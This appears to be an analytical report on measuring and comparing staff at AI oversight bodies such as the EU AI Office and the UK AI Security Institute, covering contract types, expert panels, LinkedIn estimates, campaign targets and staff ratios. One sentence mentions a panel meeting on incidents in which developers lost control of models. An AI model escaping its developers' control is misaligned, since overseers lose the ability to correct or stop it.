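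The median is a clear improvement on the total. In a team with one 20-year veteran and four people with two years each, the total is 28 years and the mean is 5.6, but the median is 2, which is exactly right for four of the five people. The median doesn't rise when a body hires more people with the same experience, so it has to appear beside a headcount. It would be better still to publish the number of staff in each of a few bands, such as under two years, two to five, and more than five, with a written definition of what counts as experience. Readers could then see whether a body had a few veterans, many beginners or a mixture. The bands would need to be broad, because narrow ones could identify individuals in a team of 30.

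### Experience at the companies under test

If a measure gives credit for time at AI companies, it also gives credit for ties to the companies that the body is supposed to check. The Taskforce argued that a "neutral third party" was needed because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". In the same report, it advertised its researchers' experience at DeepMind and Microsoft.

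People who have trained frontier models know where problems tend to arise and which of a developer's claims to question, and few people learn this anywhere else. But they may also have friends at their old company, own its shares or hope to go back. The Taskforce's staff were subject to DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy and to the civil service rules on taking jobs after leaving government.

Current ties to industry are a more serious concern than past ones. Haeck (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*, reported objections when the chair of Siemens became an adviser to the Commission on industrial uses of AI. A researcher who has left a company and sold its shares no longer has such ties to it, but their total years of experience would not show the difference. If conflict rules kept a former DeepMind researcher from testing Google's models, that person's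 years at DeepMind would still count in full.

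## Contract staff, secondees, contractors and outside experts

Some of the people who do technical work for oversight bodies are still employed elsewhere, such as at a university, a non-profit or a national ministry. Others are employees on contracts of a few years. Official counts usually include everyone on the payroll, permanent or not, but it is often unclear whether they include anyone else. The number of people not on the payroll can be large. The EU AI Office, for example, has about 145 staff and can also call on 60 outside experts.

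| Arrangement | Employer | Usual treatment in staff counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU contract agent | The Commission | Included, except in tables of authorised posts |
| Secondee | Usually the lender | Varies, often without explanation |
| Part-time academic | The university, the body or both | One person in a headcount, a fraction in FTE |
| Contractor | A firm, or self-employed | Usually left out |
| Member of an expert panel | Usually a university | Left out |
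| Employee of a partner organisation | The partner | Left out |

### One-year contracts at the AI Office

All of the roughly 40 jobs that the European Commission advertised in July 2026 are for contract agents. According to the call, the first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. The legal basis is Article 3b of the EU's employment rules for non-permanent staff, which covers "auxiliary tasks". This is a modest description of the work, since the recruits may evaluate models for systemic risks and investigate possible breaches of the AI Act.

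The EU sorts contract agents into four function groups, from manual work in group I to administrative, advisory and similar technical work in group IV. The July call puts paralegals in group III and technology specialists in group IV, along with legal officers and operations specialists, so a count of group IV staff would not isolate technical staff. Contract type doesn't identify them either. In the European Commission's *Administrative agent* (2025), the AI Safety unit offered an Article 3b contract for an office support job in group II.

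Only one of the four profiles is technical, and the share of the 40 jobs that will go to it is unknown. Even after the Commission fills the jobs, the lawyers will be easier to count than the technologists. A legal officer needs a law degree and two or three years' experience in a field such as EU digital law. Technology specialists need only identify with one of the listed areas of expertise or have a complementary mix of skills, and the call sets no minimum years of experience for them.

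Contract agents count as Commission staff. The European Commission's *Commission staff* gives a total of around 32,000 "permanent and contract employees". The Commission lists the professions of AI Office employees but not their types of contract.

The nearest official breakdown is in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the use of contract staff* (2025), which covers DG CONNECT, the department that contains the AI Office. At the end of 2024, DG CONNECT had 215 people on Article 3b contracts, 45 more than a year earlier, and 166 of the 215 were in group IV. The AI Office opened that year and probably accounts for some of the increase, but the report has no figures below department level. The Commission took these headcounts from payroll data and warns that its budget documents can give different numbers for contract staff, partly because those documents use another date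 and include FTE estimates.

Counting only permanent officials would miss a large part of the workforce. In the EU institutions, the share of staff on fixed-term contracts rose from 28% in 2019 to 34% in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report*. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Civil service* (2024), the audit behind those figures, describes "a significant increase" in temporary staff from alternative recruitment channels. The share is probably much higher in the AI Office's new enforcement work, where the Commission planned to use 48 external staff and only five officials or temporary staff.

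### Seconded national experts, the JRC and ENISA

Seconded national experts work at the Commission on loan, usually from national administrations. Sources differ on whether they are staff. The Brussels Times calls them a "special category of temporary staff", while a recruitment notice from the European Commission (2026) lists them separately from officials, temporary agents and contract agents. The EU's overall staff figures probably leave them out. In 2023 the workforce was 66% officials, 23% contract staff and 11% temporary staff, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors warns against risk of excessive use*. Those shares add up to 100%, so they exclude secondees unless the temporary staff include them.

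Some secondees may not appear in the budget either. The Spanish foreign ministry's file name for the 2026 notice includes "sin coste" ("without cost"), which presumably means the expert's home employer would pay for everything. The AI Office hasn't stated whether its total of 145 includes secondees.

The office also gets help from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, which helps to run the secretariat of the office's expert panel. The European Commission says the JRC and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, will also build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity. JRC staff are on the Commission's payroll but are not counted in the AI Office's total. The JRC had 1,114 contract staff at the end of 2024, more than seven times the AI Office's current staff, though most of them work on subjects other than AI.

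ENISA is a separate agency with its own payroll. Pisonero Hernández reported that the support Virkkunen mentioned in June goes to DG CONNECT and its cybersecurity unit. That unit isn't one of the AI Office's six units. An ENISA expert could therefore help the Commission understand a model like Mythos without working for the AI Office.

The Commission also plans to fund a new EU evaluation capacity. It expects this to be operational in 2027 and to support the AI Office through third-party assessments. If outside organisations run it, people outside the office's headcount could do much of its model testing.

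### The 60 members of the Scientific Panel

The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel in June 2026 to advise the AI Office and national authorities. According to the Commission's page on the panel, its 60 members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. Most work at universities. Members can alert the office to systemic risks and advise it on classifying and evaluating models. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting whose subjects included incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

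The same page describes all 60 as "leading technical experts", but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also allows members to be chosen for expertise in fundamental rights, equality and the sectors that use AI. One member, Michèle Finck, is a law professor, so the panel has fewer than 60 machine-learning experts.

Few panel members are likely to be working for the AI Office on any given day. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It pays only the people in these roles, and only if the office requested the task. Other members can claim travel expenses, and they may start work on their own initiative without pay. If the office had three open requests, at most nine members would be doing paid work on them.

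Panel members can also do work that the office's own engineers would otherwise do. As Lawfare explains, the office can appoint them to evaluate a model and can demand access to it for the evaluation, including its source code. The Commission must first check whether the appointment would compromise the independence of the expert's current panel work. If it would, another member has to take over the panel work. National authorities can also ask the panel for help, so the AI Office can't treat all 60 members as its own reserve staff.

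Adding the panel to the office's staff could also count someone twice. The European Commission announced Alessandro Abate's appointment as Lead Scientific Adviser on 31 July, but he was still on the list of panel members when the Commission updated it in November.

### Professors, secondees and partners at the UK Taskforce

The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce relied on outsiders from the start. In its first report, in September 2023, it announced that Yarin Gal would join as research director but remain an associate professor at Oxford. The report doesn't give the number of days a week Gal would work for the government, so Gal's FTE is unknown. The report is even vaguer about David Krueger, who would be "working with the Taskforce" on its research plans until the AI Safety Summit that November while leading a research group at Cambridge.

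Two more people came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways of governing new technology. Its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, were to help develop tests of how frontier models affect society. This was part of the Taskforce's core work, but the report lists them under partnerships, not recruitment. It is unclear whether the Taskforce counted their experience, or Gal's, in the total of over 50 years that it announced.

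Other partners did technical work for the Taskforce without lending it staff. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, would help assess risks just beyond the current frontier. Trail of Bits, a security firm, would study how frontier AI could affect cybersecurity, in a project led by Heidy Khlaaf. The Taskforce also worked with a data science team at the Prime Minister's office to provide computing infrastructure for the Taskforce's researchers. The team's members were civil servants, but they did not work at the Taskforce or its parent department, DSIT.

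The Taskforce also had an advisory board, but only two of its seven initial members, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were AI researchers. The others included the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a family doctor. Bengio is now on the EU's Scientific Panel, so if the UK and the EU both counted their advisers, he could appear in both sets of figures.

### What official records separate

UK departments' annual accounts split the average number of staff, in FTE, between permanent employees and others. The "others" include agency workers, people on short-term contracts and secondees whose costs the department mostly pays. A separate table covers off-payroll workers who earn at least £245 a day. Siddarth and Huang could have appeared under "others" if DSIT paid most of their costs, or nowhere if their non-profit did. Payments to a firm like Trail of Bits would appear as spending, with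 no headcount.

DSIT's staff tables combine AISI's staff with the rest of the department. The Taskforce said in its first report that its spending would likewise be covered in DSIT's accounts. Anyone wanting to separate AISI's permanent employees from its secondees and contractors would have to ask DSIT for the figures.

Such a request can work if the government already collects the data. The Cabinet Office surveys cybersecurity teams across government every two years. The 2023 survey found 251 vacancies and 295 contractors, according to a minister's answer in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of St Albans asks about government cybersecurity roles* (2025). The vacancies would have appeared in a count of authorised posts, and the contractors in a count of everyone at work. These figures may overlap, because contractors could be covering vacant posts. The answer doesn't give the number of permanent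 staff, so readers can't tell from it how heavily the teams relied on contractors. The figures were also two years old when the minister gave them.

US agencies can borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. An assignment lasts up to two years and can be extended by up to two more. The agency can either appoint the person, which puts them on the federal payroll for that period, or take them on detail, which leaves them on their home employer's payroll. A count based on federal personnel records might therefore include a professor appointed to CAISI but miss one on detail there who does the same work.

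NIST's website distinguishes its employees from other people who work there. *Jodi Casabianca* (2026), the NIST staff page of a CAISI research scientist, has "(Fed)", for federal employee, after the name. Guest researchers and other non-employees usually have "(Assoc)", for associate. An outsider could use these labels to sort the CAISI staff who have web pages. But "associate" covers both contractors and visiting academics, so the label doesn't show why someone is there or how much time they spend on the work.

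### Whether outsiders should count

The best reason to count outsiders is that a body can use their skills. The EU's auditors found that seconded national experts bring technical knowledge at short notice, The Brussels Times reported. Competitions for permanent EU posts are much slower, and the EU has yet to meet its target of cutting them from 15 months to six. The UK Taskforce had eight weeks between its first report and the AI Safety Summit, so it made sense to work with outsiders who already knew how to test models, and a count of its employees would have missed their expertise.

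The auditors warned that relying on secondees can put continuity at risk, since they may take their knowledge back to their home employer. This concern applies less strongly to contract agents. An agent who starts at the AI Office in January 2027 can't stay on that type of contract beyond January 2033, but a permanent engineer might well leave for an AI company before then.

Independence is harder to judge from a staff figure. Members of the Scientific Panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their impartiality, and the Commission must publish their declarations of interest. The UK Taskforce applied DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy to its own appointments, but its first report mentions no such rule for partner organisations. One partner, ARC Evals, had worked with two of the companies whose models the government wanted to test, which gave it useful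 experience but also a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Outsiders also lack the legal authority of the body they help. To request information from a developer, the panel's rapporteur needs the support of at least a third of the members, or 20 people, and the AI Office can still refuse to pass on the request. Even the office's own contract agents work under the supervision of officials or temporary staff. Ten more outside experts would help the office analyse a developer's answers, but only the Commission can demand those answers or impose a fine.

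Contract agents belong in the main count because they are employees and the office can assign them to its most urgent work. For everyone else, the most informative figure would be days worked in the past year, reported on a separate line. The EU already counts some experts' work in days. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1324* (2025) limits the days for which experts on medical devices can claim pay. For the largest category of task, the limit is 21 days for a rapporteur and four for a reviewer.

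Under those limits, a panel may add little to a body's capacity. Suppose the AI panel completed ten large tasks a year, and the rapporteur and both contributors each worked 21 days on every task. Together they would work 630 days, equal to about three full-time jobs at 220 working days a year. Adding the panel's 60 members to the AI Office's headcount would then overstate the panel's contribution by a factor of about 20.

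An oversight body could publish its outside help in a table like this one, which uses invented figures.

| Outside help | People available | Days worked in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time secondees | 2 | 440 |
| Professor, two days a week | 1 | 88 |
| Contractors | 5 | 300 |
| Expert panel | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 68 | 918 |

The 68 people did about as much work as four full-time employees. The first column is still useful, because days worked measure only what a body has already used. A panel unused in a quiet year would add no days but might be very valuable after a serious incident. Lawfare describes the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models as thin, so having some of them on call is worth reporting.

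Most of these days worked should be easy to count, since secondees and part-time academics have agreed hours and the Commission has to work out what it owes panel members. Contractors' days are harder to count because a firm paid a fixed price may have no reason to report how long its staff spent on the job, so the body would have to require that in the contract.

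## Counts made from outside: online profiles, job advertisements and campaign figures

The US centre at NIST publishes no staff total, and the AI Office has never said how many of its people can train or test a model. Journalists, researchers and campaigners fill such gaps themselves. Some count staff from LinkedIn profiles or job advertisements, while others reuse published figures, often without checking what those figures cover.

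### Counting from LinkedIn profiles

A count from profiles starts with a search for everyone who lists the body as their current employer, but people name the same employer in different ways. Someone at the AI Office may put "European Commission" or the name of its department, DG CONNECT. AISI's staff may list either of the institute's names or its parent department, and the US centre has had three names since the spring of 2025. A search that leaves out some of these names misses staff, but one that includes "European Commission" returns thousands of people who don't work on AI.

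The next step is to remove people who shouldn't be counted. Some have left without updating their profiles. Others are advisers, trainees or members of an expert panel who list the body beside their main job. A careful counter checks each doubtful case against a second source, such as a recent paper or conference programme, and records the date of the search.

The last step is to decide who is technical. LinkedIn counts members as AI talent if they have added AI skills to their profile, work in an AI occupation, or both. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, described this rule in its 2024 edition. The OECD also publishes statistics based on LinkedIn data.

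LinkedIn's rule counts anyone who meets either a skill-based or a title-based definition, so it can produce the errors of both. LinkedIn designed the rule to compare countries and industries, where many such errors may cancel out. In a team of 38 people, three or four errors change the result by about a tenth.

Missing profiles are a larger problem. The AI Index mostly limits its LinkedIn comparisons to countries where the site covers at least 40% of the labour force. At 40% coverage, a search for the AI Safety unit's 38 people would find about 15. Coverage is presumably much better among AI researchers, who change jobs often and want recruiters to find them, but no study seems to have measured it for government AI teams.

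An outsider could measure the coverage of a LinkedIn search at a body that publishes its staff total. AISI had around 250 people in August 2025, so a search that month that found 200 of them would have covered about 80%. Applying the same rate to the AI Office would be a guess, since lawyers and career officials may use LinkedIn less than engineers do.

Another method estimates the total from two incomplete lists. Suppose an outsider finds 40 technical staff on LinkedIn and 20 names on the body's research papers, and 10 people are on both lists. Half of the authors have profiles. If authors are typical of the technical staff, the 40 profiles are also about half of the total, which is therefore about 80:

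$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 20}{10} = 80$$

But authors are probably more visible online than other staff, which would make the overlap larger and the estimate too low. With 16 people on both lists instead of 10, the same formula gives only 50.

Neither list is likely to include everyone with a security clearance. Staff who test whether a model could help someone build a weapon may leave their employer off a public profile or have no profile at all, and their results may never appear in a paper. British security officials have warned for years that foreign intelligence services approach people through fake LinkedIn accounts, which gives these staff another reason to stay off the site. The missing staff are therefore mainly people who do some of the most sensitive technical work, which makes a body with a lot of classified work look smaller relative to one with little.

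Online profiles are better for tracking moves between employers than for measuring a body's size. People often announce a new job, and one announcement is enough to show that someone has moved. Transformer's report of staff leaving the AI Office for AISI relied on such posts. It could give only a minimum number, since others could have moved without posting.

### What job advertisements can show

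Job advertisements are easier to find than staff, and they describe the work in more detail than most profiles do. They can show which skills a body lacks or expects to need, what it pays and whom it is willing to hire. Transformer used them to compare the AI Office with rival employers. The office's advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical workers at the top AI companies could easily earn seven figures. AISI advertised that it could hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, whereas the AI Office could hire only EU citizens.

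Job advertisements don't show whether anyone was hired, or who. The AI Office's post of lead scientific adviser stayed unfilled for about 19 months after it was advertised, so counting the advertisement as a member of staff would have been wrong throughout that time. A single notice can also cover one job or dozens. When the office advertised for legal and policy staff in December 2024, Voss wrote that it was unclear how many posts the office would fill.

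Automatic classification also makes these counts less reliable. The AI Index also uses job-posting data from the firm Lightcast, which treats a posting as an AI job if it asks for at least one AI skill. This works tolerably well when each posting is for one kind of job. But the AI Office's July 2026 call covered lawyers and paralegals as well as technology specialists, so a program that searched it for "machine learning" could class all the roughly 40 openings as AI jobs.

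The same call led to a mistake about the size of the office. In August, Nair reported on the news site Forkast that adding the 40 contract agents "brings the total staff to approximately 165", though the Commission was still taking applications for the jobs, which would start in 2027. The starting figure was probably wrong too, because 165 looks like the 40 openings added to the outdated "more than 125" on the European Commission's website. Adding them to the July total of 145 would have given 185, assuming the office fills every post and nobody leaves.

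### Voss's "five times the capacity"

Voss, who helped to negotiate the AI Act as a member of the European Parliament, claimed in a Euractiv article that the UK had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. Voss compared the roughly 30 AI Office staff working on the AI Act with more than 150 people at AISI. The European Business Review republished the article in December 2024.

The figure of 150 includes all AISI staff, among them managers, policy staff and administrators. Comparing it with all AI Office staff would bring the ratio below two.

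The narrower European figure is defensible because much of the AI Office doesn't work on oversight. The ratio might even be too low, since implementing the AI Act also involves rules on prohibited uses, which have little to do with frontier models. But the 150 includes AISI's administrators, while some of the AI Office's administrators presumably supported the 30 without being counted among them.

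Five times the staff is a defensible, if generous, estimate, but it doesn't imply five times the capacity. The 30 were writing rules and guidance, while the 150 were mostly testing models or supporting that work. According to Centre for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer, AISI started with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million, a ratio of about 2.5. A starting budget may cover several years, though, and is a poor guide to what a body spent in 2024.

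Voss also accused the Commission of breaking a promise of 80 additional staff for implementing the AI Act. Whether it did again depends on which staff are counted, because the Commission could have hired all 80 for the AI Office without assigning them all to the Act. The minutes that Kroet reported described the 80 as recruits for the office. Voss understood them as staff for the Act and complained that the office seemed to have spread them across other work, such as international coordination and AI for societal good.

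By the autumn of 2026, Voss was criticising the Commission's working methods, which a headcount can't measure. In a podcast that Uuk summarised, he argued that they were unsuited to a technology moving as fast as AI.

### Targets of 160 and 200

Campaigners' targets, like their counts, mean little unless readers know which staff they cover. Voss specified this, saying he wanted over 200 people in units A2 and A3, which handle compliance and safety, by the end of 2025. He took the number from Virkkunen's promise that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, would reach 200. Seven months after Voss's deadline, the two AI units had 72 people.

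According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Lawfare's summary doesn't say what roles they would fill, so it is unclear how many would be technical staff. It also doesn't give the number of people Pour Demain started from. The target is about four times the AI Safety unit's staff of 38, or slightly more than double the current staff if the compliance unit is also counted.

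The Czech news site AI Founders later linked the same number to an open letter. Its article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* ("The EU AI Act has 36 officials", 2026) reported in September that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission for 160 people by 2030. The letter is probably the July one to Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen. CERNAI, a research centre whose director signed the July letter, lists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and several MEPs among the other signatories.

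It is less certain that the letter asked for 160 people. CERNAI describes it as a call for the Commission to make full use of its enforcement powers. The Next Web and Soares describe it similarly, and none of the three mentions a staffing target. The number and the year match those in Pour Demain's report, so the letter may have repeated the report's recommendation, or AI Founders may have merged two documents. That mistake would be easy to make because there were several appeals that year. Five MEPs, including Voss, wrote to the Commission about resources in May, and Pour Demain and two other organisations sent a letter to the European Council in November. The summary of the November letter's requests in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, includes building the capacity to verify AI companies' claims but gives no number of staff.

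| Figure | Given by | Staff it covers | Deadline | Staff in late July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 200 | Voss | Compliance and safety units | End of 2025 | 72 |
| 160 | Transformer, from the office's hiring plan | Whole AI Office | End of 2025 | 145 |
| At least 160 | Pour Demain, via Lawfare | Supervision of general-purpose models | 2030 | 38 or 72 |
| 160 | Open letter, via AI Founders | Not stated | 2030 | Unknown |

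The two figures of 160 are easy to confuse. Transformer's was the planned size of the whole office, while Pour Demain's was a target for the two enforcement units, which had less than half that number. Comparing Pour Demain's figure with the office's total of 145 would wrongly suggest that the Commission had nearly met the target four years early.

AI Founders made the opposite error by treating 36 people, The Next Web's figure for the safety unit, as the enforcement team for all of Europe, which leaves out the compliance unit and every national authority. Using that number, the site advised Czech companies that enforcement would depend on complaints for now but would become systematic once the team had even half of the 160. The two enforcement units already had 72 people between them, close to that threshold of 80. The advice was also aimed at companies using AI in areas such as healthcare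 and recruitment, where national authorities do much of the supervision, so the size of a Brussels unit that studies frontier models is mostly irrelevant to them.

A low count doesn't always lead to calls for more staff. In Soares's article, Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the July letter, concluded from an estimate of about 35 enforcement staff that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That advice would also be sensible for a team of 72.

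### How old figures stay in circulation

Figures from outside sources are often out of date. Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute*, an entry in an online database, lists about 30 technical staff at AISI. The entry was last updated on 28 December 2025, four months after AISI had put the number at about 90. The lower figure almost certainly dates from spring 2024, when Hogarth reported over 30 technical researchers, but a reader would naturally assume it was as recent as the update. It is in a field labelled "llmSummary", so a language model probably produced it by condensing older text.

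When AISI announced its San Francisco office in 2024, BusinessCloud had already dropped the word "technical" from the figure of 30, reporting that the institute had "30 staff". Comparing this with the 250 people AISI had in August 2025 would suggest that it had grown eightfold in little over a year, although its technical staff had grown about threefold.

Outdated plans can also remain in circulation. An anonymous compliance glossary gives the AI Office a "target headcount of approximately 80 staff from 2026 onwards", though the office passed 80 in 2024. The figure most likely comes from the Commission's early plan to recruit 80 people on top of existing staff. The number of recruits seems to have been mistaken for the size of the whole office.

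Fortune (2026) carried the same misleading sentence about 38 additional people at the AI Office as an Associated Press story that ABC News ran. Both almost certainly came from one reporter, so finding the sentence on both sites does not confirm it. Matching staff figures are stronger evidence only if the sources counted separately, which they rarely do.

### When an outside count is better

An official figure for a body's size on a given day is nearly always better than an outside estimate, provided it is recent and clear about whom it counts. The body knows who is on its payroll, including people with security clearances and people who have never used LinkedIn. An outside estimate is useful when there is no official figure, as at the US centre, or when the official figure is out of date, as the one on the Commission's web page probably was in spring 2026. A careful search of profiles might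 then have shown that the office had grown.

Outsiders also have an advantage in comparing bodies that use different definitions, because they can apply one definition to both. A researcher could count everyone at AISI and the AI Office who has published a machine-learning paper or held a research job at an AI company. Both totals would be too low, but they would measure the same thing, unlike AISI's "technical staff" and Virkkunen's "technical backgrounds". The comparison would be fair only if coverage was similar at both bodies, so the researcher should report what share of each body's official total the search found.

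Searches of online profiles can establish a minimum number of technical staff, but not a maximum. If an outsider finds 15 people in the AI Safety unit who have trained or tested models, the unit has at least 15, but it may have more whom the search missed. Campaigners therefore can't use LinkedIn counts alone to show that a body has too few experts.

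## Comparing the EU AI Office with the UK institute: a worked example

Using official figures alone, one can report that the UK's AISI is 1.4 times the size of the EU AI Office, or that it has 4.8 times as many technical people working on advanced models. Both ratios are calculated correctly, but they compare different groups of people.

### Which figures to use

For the EU, the comparison uses the Commission official's figures from 30 July 2026: 145 people in the whole office, 72 in the two enforcement units and 38 in the AI Safety unit alone. For technical staff, it uses only the minimum of 21 implied by Virkkunen's statement in June.

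The UK total is less certain. AISI put its staff at around 250 in August 2025, and the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advertisement that closed on 6 April 2026, gives the same number. Two months later, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, an advertisement for a new co-leader, gave the total as "approximately 200 staff". If both figures were right and counted the same kinds of staff, AISI lost about 50 people in a few months while describing itself as growing. More likely, someone copied the older figure into the spring advertisement, which also uses the name AISI gave up in February 2025. The difference could also come from loose rounding of a total near 225, or from leaving out secondees or contractors in June.

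The June figure is better to use because it is newer and comes with a list of the functions it covers, from research and engineering to national security. It also makes AISI look more technical than before, with technical staff making up roughly half of the total (over 100 of about 200), compared with 36% in August 2025.

### Four ratios

| Who counts | UK | EU | UK-to-EU ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
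| All staff at both bodies | 200 | 145 | 1.4 |
| All UK staff; the two EU enforcement units | 200 | 72 | 2.8 |
| UK technical staff; everyone in the AI Safety unit | 100 | 38 | 2.6 |
| UK technical staff; the smallest majority of the AI Safety unit | 100 | 21 | 4.8 |

With the older UK total of 250, the ratio rises to 1.7 for all staff and to 3.5 for the enforcement units. The disagreement over the size of the safety unit matters much less, since using The Next Web's figure of 36 people raises the third ratio only from 2.6 to 2.8.

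Dividing all 200 AISI staff by the 36 people in the safety unit gives a ratio of 5.6, or 6.9 if the AISI figure is 250. Both ratios show a larger gap than any in the table, but they are misleading because they include AISI's policy and operations staff and leave out most of the people who do similar work in Brussels.

Several of the inputs are minimums, so a ratio of two of them could be higher or lower than the true ratio. AISI has "over 100" technical staff, and if the true number is 120, the third ratio rises to 3.2. Virkkunen's figure for the whole AI Office is "more than 140", and a higher true number would reduce the UK's lead.

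The dates also differ. AISI's figure of 250 was almost a year old by the end of July 2026, and the AI Office had grown considerably in that time. Using the June figure reduces the gap to less than two months, but these ratios will soon be out of date. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI, without stating how many years the money would cover or how much would go on staff. If the AI Office fills the 38 additional posts it wants and AISI stays at 200, the ratio of AISI's staff to the EU's enforcement units will fall from 2.8 to 1.8.

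### What each ratio is good for

The all-staff ratio of 1.4 compares the overall size of the two organisations. It may be useful for comparing running costs, but about half of the AI Office's staff don't work on enforcement.

Legislators usually want to know how many people each government employs to deal with the risks of AI, and comparing AISI with the two enforcement units comes closer to answering that. The comparison still favours the UK. AISI has its own staff for recruitment, personnel, finance and security, according to the spring advertisement, whereas the EU units can presumably rely on the rest of the Commission for much of that work. The EU units also have a wider job. According to the European Commission, since August they have had to enforce bans on manipulative AI and rules on labelling AI-generated content for some AI systems.

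For testing frontier models, the most useful ratio is 2.6, which compares AISI's technical staff with the whole AI Safety unit. It counts everyone in the unit as technical, so the UK's real lead is probably larger. The ratio of 4.8 uses the assumption least favourable to the EU, that technical staff are a bare majority. The true ratio probably lies between the two, unless AISI has many more than 100 technical staff. But this range compares unlike groups, because the UK figure seems to count people by job and the EU figure by background.

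### Different work needs different staff

Only the AI Office enforces law, so none of these ratios is the correct one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The US and Japanese institutes also started without regulatory powers, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS. A count of staff with powers to enforce AI law would give the EU 72 and AISI none.

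Those powers create work for lawyers and investigators. The Commission can interview a company's employees during an investigation, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News, and the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Replacing ten lawyers with ten engineers would raise the AI Office's technical staffing figures but probably weaken its enforcement.

The bodies also deal with models at different stages. AISI tests many models before release, by agreement with their developers. The AI Act generally exempts testing done before release, according to the New York Times article that Uuk summarised, so the AI Office's authority over that stage is unclear.

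The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, written in 2024, goes further and argues that the AI Office is not a safety institute. The Commission designed the office to implement the AI Act and later gave it the role of a safety institute. The think tank suggested that a new scientific institution might assess risks better. If the EU took that advice, the AI Office would need fewer evaluators, and the UK's apparent lead would grow even though the EU had lost no expertise.

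Whether the AI Office has too few evaluators depends on how many evaluations it has to carry out, how large they are and how much of the work outside experts can do. A ratio of 2.6 therefore doesn't show a shortage.

### A one-page disclosure

If each body published one page of staff figures a year, it would remove most of the guesswork in these comparisons. Governments already publish nearly everything such a page would need, though usually for larger organisations. For example, DSIT's monthly workforce figures and the annual ones in its *Accountability report* cover the whole department without separating out AISI. The form below combines these and other existing practices.

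| Line | What the body would enter | Who already does something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The day of the count, the same each year | UK civil service statistics, on 31 March |
| Boundary | The units covered and the size of each | The Commission, for two AI Office units in July 2026 |
| Headcount and FTE | Both, for everyone on the payroll | UK civil service statistics |
| Posts | Filled posts, and vacant posts that have funding | EU agencies, in their tables of authorised posts |
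| Role families | The number in each, with a written definition | The US government, through occupational series |
| Employment type | Permanent and fixed-term staff; secondees and other outsiders on a separate line, in days worked | DSIT, in its payroll and non-payroll figures |
| Experience | The number in each of three broad bands | AISI, in part, through its pay levels |
| Turnover | People who joined and left in the past year | GAO, for US federal agencies |

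The role families matter most, because they replace the word "technical". Five would be enough:

- Machine learning: people who build, train or test AI models.
- Engineering: people who write other software or run the computing systems.
- Other science and security: specialists in subjects such as biology, psychology or cybersecurity.
- Law and investigation: people who interpret the rules, gather evidence or handle cases.
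- Policy, management and support: everyone else.

Each person would go into the family that takes up most of their working time, so the five numbers would add up to the headcount. Readers wanting a broad count of technical staff could add the first three families, while those wanting only machine-learning experts could use the first. A regulator could also show its lawyers as part of its capacity, whereas a single figure for technical staff makes an office with many lawyers look short of engineers.

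The experience bands could be the three suggested earlier for measuring seniority, preferably counting work on AI models for any employer.

### The form filled in for both bodies

With the figures published so far, neither body's form is close to complete.

| Line | AI Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 30 July 2026 | June 2026, no day given |
| Boundary | Whole office, with totals for two of its six units | Whole institute, no totals by team |
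| Headcount | 145 | About 200 |
| FTE | **Blank** | **Blank** |
| Vacant posts | **Blank**; about 40 openings planned for 2027 | **Blank**; eight job advertisements in October 2026 |
| Role families | Five kinds of staff named, no numbers | Over 100 technical staff; the rest undivided |
| Written definitions | Only for the jobs advertised in July 2026 | **Blank** |
| Employment type | **Blank** | **Blank**, apart from 15 temporary appointments in 2025 |
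| Experience | **Blank** | **Blank**; pay levels known, but not how many people are on each |
| Turnover | **Blank** | **Blank** |

Neither total was labelled, so either figure treated here as a headcount could be in full-time equivalents (FTE). Job advertisements don't establish the number of vacancies either. At least four of the eight on the AI Security Institute's job board invited expressions of interest, which may not correspond to any vacant post.

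The AI Security Institute (AISI) could fill in some of the missing information with very little effort. Its careers page gives different interview processes and nationality rules for technical and non-technical roles. AISI must therefore classify each job before advertising it, and could publish the rule it uses. The spring advertisement also mentions automated workforce tools, so the staff data is probably easy to extract.

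Pay levels could serve as rough experience bands until the AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes better ones. Its *Cyber Security Researcher* lists total pay from £85,000–£95,000 at level 4 to £125,000–£135,000 at level 6. The number of people at each level would give some idea of seniority at AISI, but would be hard to compare with the AI Office, where nearly all the new specialists will be in a single function group.

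The lines on employment type and turnover may matter more than they seem to. Between April and October 2025, the department reported 15 temporary appointments at AISI, each with a 24-month term. Unless AISI extends their terms, these people will probably leave during 2027. They include software engineers, researchers and the chief information security officer, so losing them would hurt AISI more than a fall of 15 in its headcount suggests.

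### Objections to publishing more

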